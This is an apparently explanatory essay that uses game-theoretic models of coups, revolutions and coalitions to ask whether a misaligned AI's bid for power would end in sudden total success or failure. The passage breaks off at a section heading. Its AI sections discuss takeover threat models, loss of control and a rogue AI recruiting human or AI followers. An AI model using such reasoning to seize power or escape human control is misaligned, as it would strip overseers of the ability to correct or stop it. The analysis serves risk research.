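# Bandwagoning and All-or-Nothing Outcomes: From Military Coups to a Rising AI

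## What the question is and the terms it needs

Bandwagoning means joining a side because one expects it to win. Political scientists mostly use the word for states that ally with a rising power, but it also applies to soldiers and officials during a coup d'état. A coup is an attempt by people inside the state, usually army officers, to seize the government by force or the threat of force. If enough people bandwagon, a small early lead can grow into an all-or-nothing outcome, in which one side ends up with effectively all the power. Other struggles become protracted contests, in which two or more sides keep real power for months or years. Some researchers who study risks from artificial intelligence now draw on the literature about coups, because an AI system that tried to take power might need people, or other AI systems, to go along with it.

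A coup can take very few soldiers. Baynham (1986), in *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa*, gives three cases. Mobutu took Léopoldville, the capital of the Congo, with 200 men in September 1960. Sixty paratroopers removed General Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in December 1967. In Ghana, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 overthrew President Kwame Nkrumah in February 1966. But Baynham's examples of civil war and attempted secession also include the Congo, later Zaire, along with Nigeria. Nigerian officers split along the same regional lines as the politicians until the army "went to war with itself", in a war that lasted from 1967 to 1970.

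People joined the winning side within days of the Ghanaian coup. *Initial Measures of New Regime* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1966) reports that one of the coup's leaders put the force at 3,000 men, six times Baynham's figure but still a minority of the army. On 24 February Colonel Kotoka, who led the troops, announced in a broadcast that Nkrumah and all the ministers had lost their posts. Part of the presidential guard kept fighting until the next day. By 26 February the Chief Justice and every judge of the Supreme Court had sworn allegiance to the new council. On 27 February the chief of defence staff, who was abroad and whom the plotters had already replaced, declared his unconditional support. Some of this support may have been sincere, since crowds celebrated Nkrumah's fall in several towns, but the order of events alone doesn't show whether people acted from conviction or prudence.

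### A game with two officers

The political scientist Naunihal Singh treats coups as coordination games. He defines these as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in a review on the political science site Good Authority.

Two officers, A and B, each command a brigade in the capital. A coup is being plotted, and each must choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to join it or stay loyal to the government. A would like the coup to succeed and B would like the government to survive, but both dread their brigades firing on each other more than living under the side they didn't want to win. The table shows illustrative payoffs, with A's first in each cell and B's second.

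| | B joins | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A stays loyal** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both join, neither gains by switching alone, because A would drop from 3 to 0 and B from 2 to 0. Neither gains by switching alone if both stay loyal, either. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. This game has two stable equilibria. In one, the coup succeeds without a fight, and in the other, it never gets going. The payoffs do not determine which one occurs.

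The outcome depends on what A and B each believe the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that B puts on A joining. Joining then gives B an average payoff of 2*p*, and staying loyal gives 3(1 − *p*), so B does better by joining whenever *p* is above 3/5. The same calculation for A gives a threshold of 2/5. B prefers the government but will join the coup if more than 60% sure that A is joining. A prefers the coup but will stay loyal if B seems less than 40% likely to join. Political preference shifts the threshold, but over a wide range of beliefs, what each expects the other to do overrides it.

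Real officers have to form those beliefs quickly and on poor information. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes Singh's premise that during a coup it is hard to tell who is winning and very dangerous to choose the wrong side. Formal models of coups include the same incentives. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models an army as many officers who want to join only if others do. In the model in *When Coups Win* (Capozza 2026), the winners purge those who took the wrong side.

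Two changes to the table show how fragile the result is. In the first, the officers come from hostile regions and each would rather fight for their own side than submit to the other, so fighting is worth 2.5 to each instead of 0. A now joins and B stays loyal regardless of what the other does, so the only stable outcome is war between the brigades. This is one way to read the Nigerian case, where regional loyalty had entered the officer corps before the fighting began.

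If B in the original table instead expects a victorious plot to turn on its own helpers, B's payoff when both join falls from 2 to −1. B then stays loyal in every case, A knows it, and the coup never starts. Capozza similarly finds that a reputation for savagery helps plotters up to a point, past which "a junta feared enough is a junta not worth joining". People join an expected winner only if they also expect to be better off on the winning side than outside it.

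### Complements, substitutes and tipping points

In the original table, B loses 3 by joining if A stays loyal but gains 2 if A joins. Such actions are strategic complements, meaning that each person's reason to act grows as more others act. Actions are strategic substitutes when that reason shrinks instead. When neighbours all want a shared road repaired, for example, each has less reason to pay once others have paid.

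A coup could involve both. Once most brigades have joined, the plot will succeed with or without one more, so a cautious officer might prefer to stay in barracks and let others take the risk. Capozza argues that the threat of a purge removes that option, so undecided officers move early instead of waiting. This argument depends on the winners punishing those who waited. If they are known to forgive, waiting becomes attractive again and the rush to join should weaken.

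Complements can produce a tipping point, the level of support past which further joining sustains itself. Suppose an army has a hundred officers who all have B's payoffs, and each officer's chance of ending up on the same side as a colleague depends on how many have joined. The tipping point is then sixty. With 59 officers in the plot, each does better by going back to the government, and support falls to zero. With 61, each loyal officer does better by joining, and support rises to a hundred. Real officers differ in their thresholds and cannot count one another so exactly, and models of larger groups have to account for both.

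Officers' decisions also depend on what they know about one another's knowledge. Suppose a plotter tells officers A and B, privately and separately, that the coup is winning. Both believe it, but neither knows whether the other has heard, so each may still hold back. An announcement on national radio removes this doubt because each hears it and knows that the other hears it too. The news is then common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to Good Authority, seizing the main broadcasting station is one way plotters have persuaded soldiers that almost the whole military is behind them. The news can work even if it is false. Australian Outlook, reviewing the same book, describes plotters who bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected.

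Common knowledge can also protect a government. In Little's model, everybody knows that a regime that has survived earlier coup attempts is fairly strong. Officers may then not rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others not to.

### Bandwagoning and balancing

Balancing is the opposite of bandwagoning, or rushing to the strongest side. It means joining others against that side to avoid being dominated by it. The two ideas come from a long dispute about alliances between states. If states balance, a conqueror's gains lead others to unite against it, and power stays divided. If they bandwagon, each conquest makes the next one easier. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) reports that Stephen Walt, who made the best-known survey of alliance choices, found balancing far more common under most conditions, while critics pointed to many historical cases of bandwagoning.

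Part of the disagreement is over what "bandwagoning" means. In Walt's usage, a state bandwagons when it gives in to a threat. Schweller considers this too narrow, because states also join a rising power for a share of the spoils when nobody is threatening them. He argues that states balance to avoid losses and bandwagon to make gains. The broader usage covers both a judge who swears allegiance out of fear and an officer who does so in hope of promotion. Their motives still help predict when they will leave, since someone who joined out of fear may leave as soon as the danger passes, and someone who joined for gain may leave for a better offer.

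Balancing can involve strategic complements as well as strategic substitutes. A coalition against a dominant state may be useless until enough members have joined, which makes joining a complement. Once the coalition is strong enough, each member would rather leave further effort to the others, which makes that effort a substitute. A coalition can therefore fail because nobody dares to join first or because everybody hopes someone else will make the effort.

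### Sudden, total and irreversible

People often conflate three properties of an outcome when they talk about a "takeover". An outcome is sudden if power changes hands within hours or days, before most people can organise a response. It is total if the losing side keeps no real power, and irreversible if nobody can undo it. An all-or-nothing outcome is total by definition, but it need not be sudden or irreversible.

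The apparent coup in Lesotho in 2014 was sudden but not decisive. According to Singh, whom Blattman quotes, Prime Minister Tom Thabane fled to South Africa at the end of August, saying that the military had overthrown him. Singh judged that the coup failed because South Africa intervened and soon returned Thabane to the capital with an escort of armed police. The game among Lesotho's soldiers did not settle the outcome because South Africa, a stronger player, was outside it.

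Ghana's coup of June 1979 was sudden and gave its leaders control of the state, but that control did not last. Africa Confidential's *What will Rawlings do?* (1979) records that junior officers freed Jerry Rawlings from prison, where he had been sentenced to death for a failed coup the month before, and made him head of state. In September his council handed power to an elected president, whom Rawlings overthrew in 1981.

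Power can also shift without any sudden event. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could undermine civilian control of government, distinguishes coups from a slower process in which officials still sign decisions but automated infrastructure determines their options. It notes that democracies today erode more often through elected leaders expanding their own powers than through classic coups.

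### The argument about AI

A misaligned AI is one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers, its users or society intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. It can be active, when a system works against human oversight, or passive, when people hand over important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses this distinction. The comparison with coups concerns active loss of control, because the passive kind involves no bid for power that anyone could join or oppose.

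Definitions of loss of control differ on the properties just distinguished. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an older literature that treated it as a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. That definition makes the outcome all-or-nothing by assumption, not on the basis of evidence. More recent work treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, place scenarios on two scales, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They distinguish "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent. Persistence corresponds closely to irreversibility.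 Severity only roughly matches totality, because an accident can kill many people without transferring power to anyone, and neither scale measures speed.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes its main distinction between cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" and cases where it is impossible. It adds that even a permanent loss of control would not always mean extinction. Historical comparisons can blur this distinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to the Chilean coup of 11 September 1973. That coup was swift and ended 46 years of democratic rule, but Chile returned to elected government in 1990.

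The argument that a misaligned AI's bid for power would go the way of a coup has four steps:

1. Followers decide power struggles.
2. Followers join the side they expect to win.
3. A rising AI would depend on followers, human or artificial.
4. So its bid would end quickly, in total success or total failure.

The record of coups, civil wars and conquests can help test whether followers decide power struggles, but only with a careful definition of who counts as a follower. In Capozza's model, influence over the result comes from arms, command and closeness to the seat of power, and additional people who have none of these add nothing. The followers who matter may be a few dozen commanders, or whoever holds the equivalent positions in a power grid or a data centre.

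There is much more evidence on whether followers join the expected winner. Formal models show which payoffs make joining rational, case studies of coups and alliances show how often it happens, and experiments can vary what participants know about one another. Other experiments test whether AI agents do the same. Walt's finding about states already gives reason to doubt that the behaviour of officers in a capital generalises.

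No historical record can show whether an AI would depend on followers, so that step rests on scenario arguments. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) supports it, observing that until robots are as dexterous and as common as people, a rogue AI would need humans to act in the physical world and human industry to supply its energy and hardware. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) challenges it, arguing that a small group with highly advanced AI could carry out a coup that once took numerous conspirators. But a small conspiracy can still depend on followers, as the sixty paratroopers in Dahomey did when they needed the rest of the army to stand aside. The step fails only if AI systems can also replace the soldiers, officials and technicians whose refusal would otherwise stop the attempt.

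The conclusion could be false even if the three premises are true. Followers may disagree for a long time about who is winning, or each side may hold territory where it is the expected winner. Models of divided outcomes and the history of civil wars show how often that happens. The conclusion also does not cover whether the outcome is permanent. Followers who joined because they expected a victory have reason to leave when that expectation changes, so to show that the outcome is irreversible, the argument needs a further premise that the winner can take away their power to leave.

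## Models in which followers rush to the likely winner

### When people have different thresholds

An army of identical officers has a single tipping point, but real people differ in how many others must act before they will. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must join before the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. His main example is a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but the model also covers strikes, voting and other choices between two options that depend on how many people choose each.

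Suppose each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot would end with one participant because nobody would be willing to be the second rioter.

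The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. Granovetter concludes that inferring what individuals want from what a group does is hazardous. By the same reasoning, whether an army deserts its government within a day or ignores a plot is not a reliable guide to whether its soldiers hate the government or are loyal to it.

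Let *F*(*r*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *r*. If a share *r* has joined, the share at the next step is *F*(*r*), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, the riot stalls at around six people or fewer. Just above that value, nearly all 100 join. A more varied crowd has more people with very low thresholds, and past 12.2 there are enough of them to bring in the large group whose thresholds are near the average. Increasing the variation further reduces participation towards 50, because more people have thresholds so high that they never join.

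Complete cascades can also be fragile. Suppose that crowds of 100 form at random in a city where thresholds from 0% to 99% are equally common. Granovetter calculates that 37% of these crowds contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1, so about half of the crowds have at most one rioter. In Granovetter's simulations, when friends had more influence than strangers, the crowd in which everyone would otherwise have rioted most often stopped at one rioter.

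Part of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individual behaviour in the model makes the collective result less sensitive to such gaps, and so more predictable. Someone who occasionally acts a little early can stand in for a missing person with threshold 1. An army of slightly erratic officers might therefore tip more reliably than one of perfectly consistent officers.

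### Hidden preferences

Nobody can see anyone else's threshold, and people living under a dangerous government have good reason to hide theirs. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) uses this concealment to explain why major revolutions surprise almost everyone, including the revolutionaries.

In Kuran's model, two parties compete for power and everyone else chooses which to support in public. Each person weighs the rewards of backing a party, which grow with the party's support, against any loss of integrity from professing a view they do not hold. Kuran calls this pretence preference falsification. People disregard their own effect on the outcome, which is negligible for almost all of them. But a lieutenant stationed in the capital has more influence than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but influential part of the population can carry out a revolution.

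In one of Kuran's worked examples, the opposition starts with no public support. Support is stable at either zero or 80%, with a tipping point at 50%, so a rumour that 30% of people back the opposition would die out. If the opposition then becomes better able to reward its supporters, perhaps with money from abroad, the tipping point falls to 20% and the upper stable level rises to 100%. The same rumour would now bring down the government. An observer would not have seen this change, because public support was zero both before and after it.

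Discontent alone cannot start the process in this model. Kuran considers a society in which a fifth of the population, weighted by influence, has privately come to favour the opposition completely. Public support for the opposition stays at zero because nobody gains by going first. What people expect one another to do, or what each side can offer its supporters, must also change.

Some revolutions have surprised both outside observers and the revolutionaries themselves. In September 1977, 16 months before the fall of the Iranian monarchy, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. As late as spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. Lenin told an audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion, which began within weeks. Kuran's *Now out of Never*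 (1991) extends the explanation to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of communist governments gave those governments "an aura of invincibility".

These cases fit the theory, but Kuran chose them because they were surprises and excluded regime changes that came through prolonged civil war, so they cannot show how often a discontented population tips into open opposition. The theory is also hard to test in advance because it concerns preferences that people conceal. Still, it gives a reason to treat outward calm as weak evidence of loyalty.

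Kuran's account also predicts that the Shah's most sincere supporters would switch sides last, because people care about their integrity as well as rewards. If they cared only about rewards, everyone would switch as soon as the opposition offered more. Some supporters did hold out at great personal risk, even after the Shah had fallen. A rush to the winner can therefore leave behind some convinced opponents.

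### The global game, step by step

In both of these models, people respond to how many others have joined or seem likely to. Officers in a coup may have to commit before they can observe one another. A global game models this as a coordination game in which each player has a slightly different, noisy view of how strong the regime is. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out a standard version. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) adapts it to coups and estimates it from historical data.

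Many officers choose at the same time whether to join a coup. An officer who joins gains *b* if the regime falls and loses *k* if it survives, while one who stays out neither gains nor loses. The regime's strength, θ, is the share of officers who must join for it to fall. If θ is at or below 0, the regime falls even if nobody joins, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does.

Suppose first that all the officers know that θ is 0.4. As in the game with two officers, there are two equilibria. Either everyone joins and gains *b*, or nobody joins, because a lone rebel would lose *k*. The same holds for every strength between 0 and 1, so knowing the regime's strength is not enough to predict whether it will fall.

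Now suppose that each officer has only a private estimate *x* of the regime's strength, equal to θ plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Before seeing their estimates, the officers consider every strength equally likely (a flat prior). Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

1. An officer who gives the regime a probability *P* of falling expects *Pb* − (1 − *P*)*k* from joining. This is positive if *P* is above *k*/(*b* + *k*).
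2. A lower estimate makes the regime's fall seem more likely, so officers join if their estimate is below some cutoff *x*\*. At true strength θ, the share who join is Φ((*x*\* − θ)/σ).
3. This share shrinks as the regime gets stronger. There is therefore one critical strength θ\* at which the share joining exactly equals the share required: Φ((*x*\* − θ\*)/σ) = θ\*. Weaker regimes fall and stronger ones survive.
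4. An officer whose estimate is exactly *x*\* must be indifferent between joining and staying out. That officer's probability that the regime falls is Φ((θ\* − *x*\*)/σ), which must therefore equal *k*/(*b* + *k*).
5. A bell curve is symmetric, so the probabilities in steps 3 and 4 add up to 1. It follows that θ\* = 1 − *k*/(*b* + *k*) = *b*/(*b* + *k*).

The formula no longer depends on the size of the error, and it gives a single threshold instead of two equilibria. An officer at the cutoff doesn't know how their estimate ranks among the others, so every level of participation from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The chance that at least a share θ\* will join is then 1 − θ\*, and the officer is indifferent when that chance is just high enough to justify the risk.

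If the loss from failure is three times the gain from success (*b* = 1, *k* = 3), the threshold is 0.25. Any regime that takes more than a quarter of the officers to overthrow then survives because they fear failure, even though they could remove it by acting together and would all be better off. If the gain is three times the loss (*b* = 3, *k* = 1), the threshold rises to 0.75.

Officers can rule out the other equilibria before anyone acts by reasoning about one another, starting with the officers whose estimates are most extreme. With *b* = *k* and σ = 0.05, an officer with an estimate below 0 thinks the regime will probably collapse even if nobody attacks, and therefore joins whatever the others do. The other officers can work this out. If everyone with an estimate below 0 joins, regimes with strengths up to about 0.07 fall, so officers with estimates below 0.07 should join too. Regimes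 with strengths up to about 0.13 then fall, in the next round those up to about 0.18 do, and the rounds continue towards 0.5. The same reasoning from the other end starts with officers who are nearly sure the regime is invincible, and it also ends at 0.5.

The table shows how participation depends on strength when *b* = *k* and σ = 0.05.

| Regime strength θ | Share who join | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
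| 0.40 | 98% | Regime falls |
| 0.45 | 84% | Regime falls |
| 0.49 | 58% | Regime falls |
| 0.51 | 42% | Regime survives |
| 0.55 | 16% | Regime survives |
| 0.60 | 2% | Regime survives |

Participation falls from 84% against a regime of strength 0.45 to 16% against one of strength 0.55. With a fifth of the noise, the same drop would occur between 0.49 and 0.51. The table compares separate regimes and doesn't follow one coup from hour to hour. Everyone in the basic game chooses at once, so an early success can't draw in latecomers. To represent that, a modeller has to let people observe earlier moves, as Granovetter does, or let news change what they believe about the regime.

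The derivation also assumes that officers under pressure work through many rounds of reasoning, and Baker and colleagues report that laboratory tests have given its predictions only limited support. The dependence on *b* and *k* is easier to believe than the exact threshold, because people can become more cautious when failure has worse consequences without completing every round of reasoning.

### Public news and propaganda

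A broadcast creates common knowledge, and the global game can show how far that shifts the threshold. Suppose that *b* = *k*, that officers' private estimates have σ = 0.05, and that they all hear a public estimate with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the broadcast puts the regime's strength at 0.5, the threshold stays at 0.5. If it puts the strength at 0.4, the threshold rises to about 0.6. News that makes the regime look slightly weaker can therefore bring down a regime that would otherwise have survived, even if its true strength has not changed. Each officer reacts both to the news and to the knowledge that others will react to it.

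More precise public news can restore the indeterminacy that private noise removed. With a public estimate of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the game has stable equilibria with thresholds of about 0.01 and 0.99, so almost any regime might fall, or almost none, depending on what officers expect of one another. In general, a single equilibrium is guaranteed only if σ is no greater than √(2π)τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the public information. With private noise of σ = 0.05, τ must be at least 0.14. When public information is more precise than this, officers can rely on it so heavily that their private doubts no longer stop them from forming the same expectations.

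Ova (2026) uses this difference in *Crisis without Collapse* to argue that personalised media make revolts less likely. People in a city square know what everyone else has seen, while people with personalised feeds receive something closer to private signals. In Ova's model, people with private signals attack only when the regime is extremely weak. That conclusion depends on the payoffs, because people with only private signals still bring down regimes with strengths up to 0.75 if the gain from success is three times the loss from failure.

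Plotters and governments both try to influence these beliefs. In Bueno de Mesquita (2010), *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, a small revolutionary vanguard uses violence to convince the public that hostility to the government is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may follow and another in which it certainly won't, so even violence that is an effective signal doesn't guarantee an uprising.

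*Information Manipulation, Coordination and Regime Change* (Edmond 2007) shows that propaganda can help a regime survive even when citizens are rational, know the government is lying, and discount what they hear. Citizens still hold different beliefs, and the regime can exploit those differences if citizens' signals are precise enough. A later version of the paper (Edmond 2011) finds that more information can help the regime, while more reliable information can hurt it. A given percentage increase in reliability has exactly twice the effect of the same increase in quantity, so an information revolution that raises both equally makes the regime less likely to survive.

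Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, let the opposition send messages as well and assume that citizens take whatever they hear at face value, which makes propaganda very powerful. In the game from the table, a regime with a strength of 0.45 would normally fall, with 84% of officers joining. If it can raise every officer's estimate of its strength by 0.1 without anyone noticing, only 16% join and it survives. Lukyanov and Makhmudova find that neither side spends resources on propaganda when the regime is so weak or so strong that the outcome is already certain.

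Their result for regimes close to the threshold is less clear. According to the abstract, a regime on the brink of collapse refrains from propaganda while the opposition uses it. But in the one case they solve completely, where success and failure have equal stakes, both sides choose the same positive amount. The model gives stronger support to the claim that propaganda matters most in close contests than to any claim about which side will use it.

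Lukyanov and Makhmudova also add partisans who attack whatever they hear. If partisans make up a share α of the population, the threshold becomes α + (1 − α)*b*/(*b* + *k*). When *b* = *k*, a 10% share of partisans raises it from 0.5 to 0.55. When the loss from failure is three times the gain from success, the same share raises it from 0.25 to 0.325. The increase is larger in the second case because more of the partisans would otherwise not have attacked.

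### What people learn when a regime survives

A failed attack also gives everyone public information about the regime. In a model by Angeletos and colleagues, people can attack repeatedly and learn about the regime's strength over time. Suppose the threshold in the first round is 0.5 and the regime survives. Everyone then knows that its strength is above 0.5, including the officers who had estimated it at 0.3 and joined the attack. Nobody can still believe that the regime would fall to an attack without broad support, so there is always an equilibrium with no further attacks, and it is the only equilibrium if nobody receives new information.

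After a failed attack, new private information can make another one possible. It gives people reason to put less weight on what they learned from the failure and, if they initially believed the regime to be strong, on that belief too. Angeletos and colleagues find that the game can then alternate between calm phases, in which no attack can happen, and phases of distress, in which a large attack is possible but not certain. The regime's strength can determine whether it eventually falls without determining when, or after how many attempts.

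This learning makes attacks strategic substitutes across time. Within a single attack, each participant makes joining more attractive to the others. But the larger a failed attack was, the stronger the regime must be to have survived it, and the less reason anyone has to attack again soon.

The effect weakens if the regime's strength can change. A defeat or an economic crisis may make the lesson of an earlier failure outdated, and Angeletos and colleagues show that a sufficiently bad shock can make an attack inevitable. In some equilibria of Little's model, officers also never rebel after a regime survives, but in others later attempts occur. Little concludes that new regimes are especially prone to coups. Among those that survive the initial turmoil, conditions that ought to predict coup attempts, such as dissatisfaction among officers, may have little consistent effect.

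In these models, a struggle can therefore last for years even if each attempt is over in a day. Whether it looks sudden or long depends partly on whether one considers a single attempt or the whole series.

### The threat of a purge

In the basic game, an officer who stays out loses nothing. We can add the purges in Capozza's model by having successful plotters impose a loss *q* on everyone who stayed out. Joining a winning coup is then better than staying out by *b* + *q*, and the threshold becomes (*b* + *q*)/(*b* + *q* + *k*). With *b* = 1 and *k* = 3, a purge with *q* = 2 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5, so officers become much more willing to join a coup they like no better than before.

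Purges also harm the people who carry them out, because they remove competent officers and leave a weaker state to govern. Suppose a purge of severity *q* reduces the payoff of each member of the winning side by *q*²/4. A severity of 2 now raises the threshold only to 0.4. At 4 the threshold is back to 0.25, because the purge takes as much from the winners as it adds to the penalty for staying out. At 5, being on the winning side is worse than being purged, and nobody joins. Capozza's model reaches a similar limit, where terror damages the state so much that it is no longer worth taking and the risk of a coup disappears.

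Capozza also finds that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them. The basic game suggests one reason. Officers have less to lose by rebelling if the government also punishes those who stay loyal. Suppose that rebels lose 3 when a coup fails, but that the government also takes 2 from loyal officers. Joining the coup then adds only 1 to an officer's loss, and with *b* = 1 the threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

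In Capozza's model, plotters move as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk of hanging. The success rate of observed coups therefore reflects how much risk plotters accept for a given reward, rather than how strong the regimes are. In the basic game, the lowest acceptable chance is *k*/(*b* + *k*), or one-half when the gain from success equals the loss from failure. Capozza offers this to explain why about half of coups succeed and why that rate has barely moved as attempts have become rarer.

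### What the models take for granted

All these models allow only two sides. An officer can attack the regime or not, but cannot form a third faction, invite a foreign army or negotiate a separate peace. Granovetter explicitly limits his model to choices between two options. Kuran lets people privately hold any position between the two parties' programmes but assumes that everybody does better by publicly supporting one party than by staying independent. That assumption may suit a capital city where soldiers demand an immediate answer, but it is less suitable for a provincial commander who can wait behind a river for weeks.

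The global game is also set up so that anyone who does not attack helps the regime survive, which means that caution protects it. In some coups, such as the one in Dahomey, inaction helps the plotters. If the government is the side that needs active defenders, fear of choosing wrongly keeps people from defending it, and the predicted outcome can reverse.

The total victory comes from the payoffs, not from the officers' behaviour. At a strength of 0.49, 58% of the officers join, yet the regime falls completely. In a real army, the other 42% might retreat to a region they control and continue the war. Kuran's model is more flexible because each side's power depends on its share of support. When support for the opposition jumps from zero to 80%, power changes hands suddenly, but the old party keeps a following and perhaps some influence. Change is sudden in these models because of the way people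 respond to one another, but a total victory requires a further assumption about what the losers can keep.

Some of these models also assume that a bandwagon cannot be reversed. The game in Angeletos and colleagues ends when the regime falls, so nobody can attack its successor. In Granovetter's basic model, rioters cannot go home, although he notes that departures could set off a bandwagon in reverse. Kuran argues that leaders of successful revolutions remember how quickly the old government lost its support, and that they suppress even their former allies because they fear the next movement would spread just as fast.

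## Models of balancing, divided outcomes and total victory

### Promises that a winner can break

If the leaders of successful revolutions suppress their former allies, as Kuran argues, people who foresee this have a reason not to help them win. A plotter who needs a brigade today can promise its commander a ministry. After the victory, the plotter no longer needs the brigade and may prefer to give the ministry to a relative, and nobody can enforce the promise. This is a commitment problem, because both sides would gain if the promise were binding, but both know that the plotter will later do better by breaking it.

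Commitment problems can also lead people to fight a rising power before it grows stronger. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon made this one of his main explanations for wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would. Suppose two rivals must divide something worth 100, and a war costs each of them 10. Today each has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 40 from fighting. Next year the second rival's chance will be 80%. It will then expect 70 from fighting and accept no less in a settlement, which leaves the first rival at most 30. The first rival therefore attacks now. Both would prefer a lasting even split to war, but the second cannot commit to keeping it once it is stronger. If the second rival's chance were to rise only to 65%, the first could still hope for up to 45 and might wait.

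The economists Baliga and Sjostrom describe two fears that can lead a state to attack even if it wants only security. In a "Hobbesian trap", it fears that its opponent will strike first, and in a "Thucydides trap", it fears that its opponent is becoming too powerful.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, applies the commitment problem to leaders and their supporters. In one of his examples, a ruler collects 90 a year (the model does not specify the unit of time) until a challenger arrives, on average once every five years. The ruler and challenger then fight, each with captains who bear a cost of 5 for going into battle. Everyone discounts future income at 5% a year. In equilibrium, each side has 30 captains and an even chance of winning.

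1. An income of 1 a year that lasts until the next challenge is worth 1/(0.05 + 0.2) = 4 today.
2. A captain with an even chance of victory needs a reward worth 10 to justify a cost of 5. That is an income of 2.5 a year.
3. Thirty captains cost 75 a year, which leaves the ruler 15. Counting the chance of surviving later challenges, an honest ruler's position is worth 100.
4. A ruler who pays nobody keeps all 90 until the next challenger arrives and wins unopposed. That position is worth 360.

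A victorious leader would therefore cheat, and captains who foresee this will not fight. Telling one another about broken promises and withdrawing their support together isn't enough to prevent this, because the ruler still keeps the full 90 until a challenger appears. A leader with such a "weak court" cannot recruit anyone against rivals who have more than about 16 captains. For a leader who deals with each captain separately, the limit is about 12.

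Myerson's solution is a "strong court", whose members can bring the ruler down at once. The ruler then gets nothing from cheating and 100 from keeping the promise, so captains can believe it. Leaders gain support by giving their supporters the power to remove them. In *Accessing the State*, Meng similarly argues that institutions bind a dictator only if they give other elites access to the state, and so strengthen potential challengers.

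Even with a strong court, the captains face a coordination game. Against 30 opponents, a leader with fewer than about six captains is so unlikely to win that the captains would demand more pay than the whole revenue could cover. The revenue also cannot support more than about 48 captains, so joining stops well before everyone is on the same side. While the coalition is small, each captain who joins makes joining more attractive to others, but later recruits compete for a fixed sum.

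The problem arises only because Myerson assumes a ruler can govern between battles without the captains. If the ruler needed them every day to collect taxes, cheating them would immediately cut off the revenue, and a promise to pay them would be believable without a court.

### Coalitions among people who cannot trust one another

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) study coalitions whose members cannot make binding promises. In their model, any group with more than half of the total power of those still present can permanently remove everyone else. People want first to survive, and then to share power with as few and as weak partners as possible. A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to remove the rest and itself self-enforcing.

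If three players have powers 3, 4 and 5, any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and would remove the weaker. For example, if players 4 and 5 removed player 3, player 5 would then remove player 4. Player 4 therefore protects player 3 out of self-interest, and all three survive.

If a player with power 10 enters, the original three, who have 12 between them, can remove it and then live safely together. None of them can safely join the newcomer, because it is stronger than any two of them combined. Even players 4 and 5 together would have only 9 against its 10, so it would remove them as soon as the other player was gone.

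| Power of the fourth player | Share of all power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | The other three remove it |
| 11 | 48% | The other three remove it |
| 12 | 50% | All four survive |
| 13 | 52% | It rules alone |

At 12, the other three hold exactly half the power, which is not enough to remove the newcomer. The newcomer and any one partner could remove the remaining two, but the newcomer would then remove its partner, so nobody agrees to help.

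Balancing works until one player has more than half of all power, and then it fails completely. A player that grows from 11 to 13 goes from certain removal to sole rule. The outcome is all-or-nothing even though no player bandwagons. A player that can pass the halfway mark before the others act therefore never has to face their coalition.

Small changes in the balance among the weaker players matter too. If their powers are 3, 4 and 4, the two equal players can trust each other, because neither could remove the other, and they remove player 3. A rule that makes removal harder can have the same effect. Suppose removal takes more than 60% of the power present. In the original trio, player 5 could then no longer remove player 4, since player 5 has only 56% of their combined power. The two can safely form a pair, and their 75% of the trio's power is enough to remove player 3.

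The model allows bargaining only over survival, and anyone a coalition removes cannot return. It also assumes that the stronger side always wins and does so without losses, which produces the abrupt change at one half.

### How much an advantage is worth

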